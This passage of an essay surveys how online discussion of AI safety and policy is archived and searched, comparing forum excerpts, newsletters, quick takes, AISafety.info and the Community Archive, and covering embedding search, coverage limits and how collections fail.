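Contributors exported their tweets at different times, so a person may seem to have stopped discussing a subject when their export just ends there. For questions about change over time, Duderstadt and colleagues use only tweets from before 1 June 2024 by people who exported their tweets after that date. This precaution is worth copying, and it keeps 86% of the data.

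### Selections made by hand

On 6 August 2022, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and former head of policy at OpenAI, offered on Twitter to post one "spicy take" about AI policy for each like he received. Upcarta, a site that collects links and people's remarks about them, has a page of the enthusiastic reactions. One reader asked for someone to compile the takes into a post on the EA Forum, where people working on alignment would see them.

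*Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)* did appear there, but it contains only the poster's favourite excerpts. The poster presents it as following a suggestion that people post links on the Forum to nearly all relevant writing, not as an answer to the request.

Upcarta preserves a fuller copy of the thread, *Thread by Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), which shows what the selection changes. The first take is that much of the policy work at large technology companies consists of distracting governments from some area of progress. The second is that most people in AI policy seem uninterested in how the technology works. The third is that China has a much better-developed approach to AI policy than Europe or the United States.

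The Forum post opens with the second take, then quotes another, that Western governments are too far behind to know how to regulate AI. Ellipses mark the omissions between excerpts but don't show how much is missing. It is therefore safer to quote Clark from the thread itself and use the excerpts only as a guide to it.

Other people recommended the thread without copying any of it. Scene Wiki's *Jack Clark* calls Clark very knowledgeable, jokes that the thread does not really contain 1,602 takes, and tells readers to click on the tweet. Clicking was enough to read the takes in 2022, but readers without an account now see only the first tweet, which contains just the offer.

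Another EA Forum post gathered 20 critiques of AI safety from Twitter, though its compiler admitted that one was not really a critique. One reader who rarely used Twitter found the post interesting but did not know who the critics were and wanted some cultural background. The compiler described such tweets as influential among people who build AI. Another reader doubted this and thought that most of the tweets, apart from those by two authors, were closer to in-jokes from the edges of the effective altruism community.

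A simple remedy for these complaints is to add a line about each author's work and approximate follower count at the time. Readers could then judge whether a tweet represents a common view among AI researchers or one person's joke. The reader who complained about the selection also said it had introduced them to critics they had not known, so even an unrepresentative list can lead people to arguments they would otherwise miss.

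### Newsletters, quick takes and answer sites

Newsletter writers copy many Twitter posts without setting out to build an archive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes posts at length in his weekly AI newsletter and arranges them by subject. *AI #138 Part 2*, for example, has a section on a speech by Clark, followed by one on another person's response and one titled "A Better Way To Disagree". Readers can therefore find a statement and the reactions to it together, which they couldn't do in a file of one person's tweets.

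In the same contents list, he calls the speech sincere and excellent and writes of the response that "some aim to divide". Readers see his verdict before the evidence, as they do in his transcript of LeCun and Yudkowsky. His newsletters are still among the better places to look for a lost tweet from a known week, because they cover so much and their text is on the open web. They are less useful to someone who doesn't know the date, since a title such as "AI #138" doesn't show who was arguing.

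Simon Willison, a programmer, keeps quotations with less commentary. *4 items tagged “jackclark”* gives each quotation its own entry, dated to the minute. In one from March 2023, Jack Clark writes that people will discover GPT-4's abilities collectively over the coming years. The entries are easy to find and cite, but there are only four, and they don't show who disagreed with them.

#### Bringing short posts back to the forums

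LessWrong and the EA Forum have tried to make copying unnecessary. Since 2019 both have offered short posts, now called quick takes, for ideas an author would not write up as an essay. Each author's quick takes appear together on one public page with other people's replies. Writers get some of the informality they valued on Facebook, and search engines can index the posts from the start.

*Heramb Podar's quick takes* is a typical example. It includes remarks on why governments move slowly and a complaint that too few effective altruists respond to public consultations. A reply appears directly below. On Twitter, an outsider would probably have missed both the later remarks and the reply.

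Quick takes don't recover old arguments, and they save only what people choose to write there. An author can paste a Twitter post into a quick take, but someone still has to copy the replies.

#### From a Discord server to a website

AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI safety, grew out of the Discord community around Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject. A bot called Stampy brought viewers' questions from YouTube into the server for members to answer. Volunteers and staff later turned the project into a public website of edited articles.

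This way of preserving a chat community's knowledge avoids most permission problems, because people write the answers for publication. A newcomer gets one clear answer instead of forty messages. But because the site collects distilled answers, it can't show who in the community first made a point, or who objected before the editors settled on an answer.

#### Authors who write mostly on social platforms

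Readers looking for Yudkowsky's Facebook posts often depend on individual reposts. Even the copies of his two AlphaGo posts are on different sites. Yudkowsky could fill many of the gaps by publishing the posts from his Facebook data export.

The same approach would work for researchers who write mainly on Twitter, such as Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for exploring how language models behave. According to xiq, Janus has suggested that leading AI companies train their models on the Community Archive. A personal export from Discord saves a researcher's messages, but they are hard to follow because chat messages depend so heavily on the ones before them.

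### Searching with AI

An ordinary search matches the words someone types, so a search for "instrumental convergence" misses a tweet that makes the same argument about a robot and its off switch without using the term. Embedding search can find that tweet. Software converts each tweet into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the query the same way and returns the tweets whose numbers are closest to the query's.

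Variengien and xiq describe Magic Search, a tool by Sofia Vanhanen for the Community Archive that uses people's tweets to match them with others who share their interests. Glama's *Community Archive MCP Server* describes software that lets Anthropic's AI model Claude search the archive's tweets by keyword, list the contributors and fetch any contributor's tweets. A model can make up for the limits of keyword search by trying many phrasings.

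Shehata was more interested in searching posts than summarizing them. His example was the writer Patrick McKenzie, who has answered many of the same questions on Twitter over the years. Shehata wanted to find the answer McKenzie had already given, rather than have a language model make one up in his style. The same preference makes sense for alignment arguments, because people searching for them often want the exact wording and date.

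The archive's founders are more ambitious. In *deriving strands of discourse from a single tweet*, xiq and Variengien investigate how particular ideas spread, partly by hand and partly with language models and groups of tweets with similar meanings. They hope that AI agents will eventually map debates as well as Mowshowitz's newsletter does, setting out the best case for each position.

They give no measurements of how well any of these tools find or summarise arguments. A small test would be easy to run. Someone could choose 30 exchanges known to be in the archive and describe each in a sentence to a person who has not read them. That person then searches for all 30. If they find 24, the search finds about 80% of such exchanges, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. To test summaries, the same person could check whether each includes the strongest objection and links to the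 tweet that made it.

Better search can't make up for poor coverage. If the archive has both sides of a quarter of all exchanges, and a search finds 80% of those, the reader recovers 20% of the total. Perfect search would raise this only to 25%. With the original search, persuading more people to upload until the archive had both sides of half the exchanges would raise it to 40%.

Missing replies are a particular danger when a language model summarizes an argument. Given only one person's posts, the model can write a fluent account of both sides by inferring the opponent's case from that person's answers. A collector who publishes such summaries should require a link for every claim and label any position the model inferred.

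### How the collections compare

| Collection | Coverage | Searching | Context | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Archive | Volunteers' surviving tweets | By keyword or meaning | Shows what a tweet answers, often without its text | Small team funded by grants |
| EA Forum excerpts from Clark | One reader's favourites | Easy | Gaps marked, replies missing | Very little |
| 20 critiques from Twitter | One compiler's finds | Easy | Little about the authors | Very little |
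| Mowshowitz's newsletter | Posts he considers notable | Easy with a phrase or date | Often includes reactions | One writer |
| Willison's blog | A few quotations | Easy, with tags | Date and author | One writer |
| Quick takes | Whatever authors post there | Easy | Replies included | Forum staff |
| AISafety.info | Common questions | Easy | Reasoning without the conversation | Volunteers and staff |

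### How collections fail

Most collections favour famous people, because compilers choose posts they have seen, and these tend to be by people with many followers. Open archives have the same bias when their founders recruit prominent accounts first, as the Community Archive's did. Shehata proposed asking the community whose tweets it most wanted. Starting with popular accounts is a sensible way to attract users, but a collector who cares about arguments should also recruit the people who most often replied to those accounts, because their objections are less likely to exist anywhere else.

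Many collections are full of links that no longer work. If a compiler records only a link, readers depend on X or Facebook to keep the post available. Copying the text and keeping the link beside it is safer. Even a dead link can help a reader date the post or find an archived copy.

Collections also depend on very few people. Most of the Community Archive's budget was for one person's living costs, and Epistemic Garden describes its most recent work as a different project, helping people find relationships and opportunities. X could also take legal action. The founders acknowledged on Manifund that they did not strictly follow X's terms, and said they would turn to data from Bluesky, a rival platform, if X pursued them.

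The archive is nevertheless better prepared for its founders' departure than most. Its code is public, its licence lets anyone republish the data, and xiqo promised at launch to try to distribute complete copies if the project closed. The data would be safer still if somebody outside the team downloaded a copy now and checked that it opens. A newsletter or a private collection of quotations may have no such plan, in which case its readers can only save the pages they need.

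Collections often have no way to correct a mistake once people have copied it. Commenters can point out an error under a Forum post, and Mowshowitz has changed a line after a reader objected. Contributors to the Community Archive can delete their own upload, but after the Twitter Circle exposure nobody could reach every person who might have downloaded the private tweets. An outsider who is misquoted in a contributor's upload cannot delete it. Whoever runs a collection should publish a contact address, number each release and list what changed, so that someone with an old copy can at least find out that a quotation in it is wrong.
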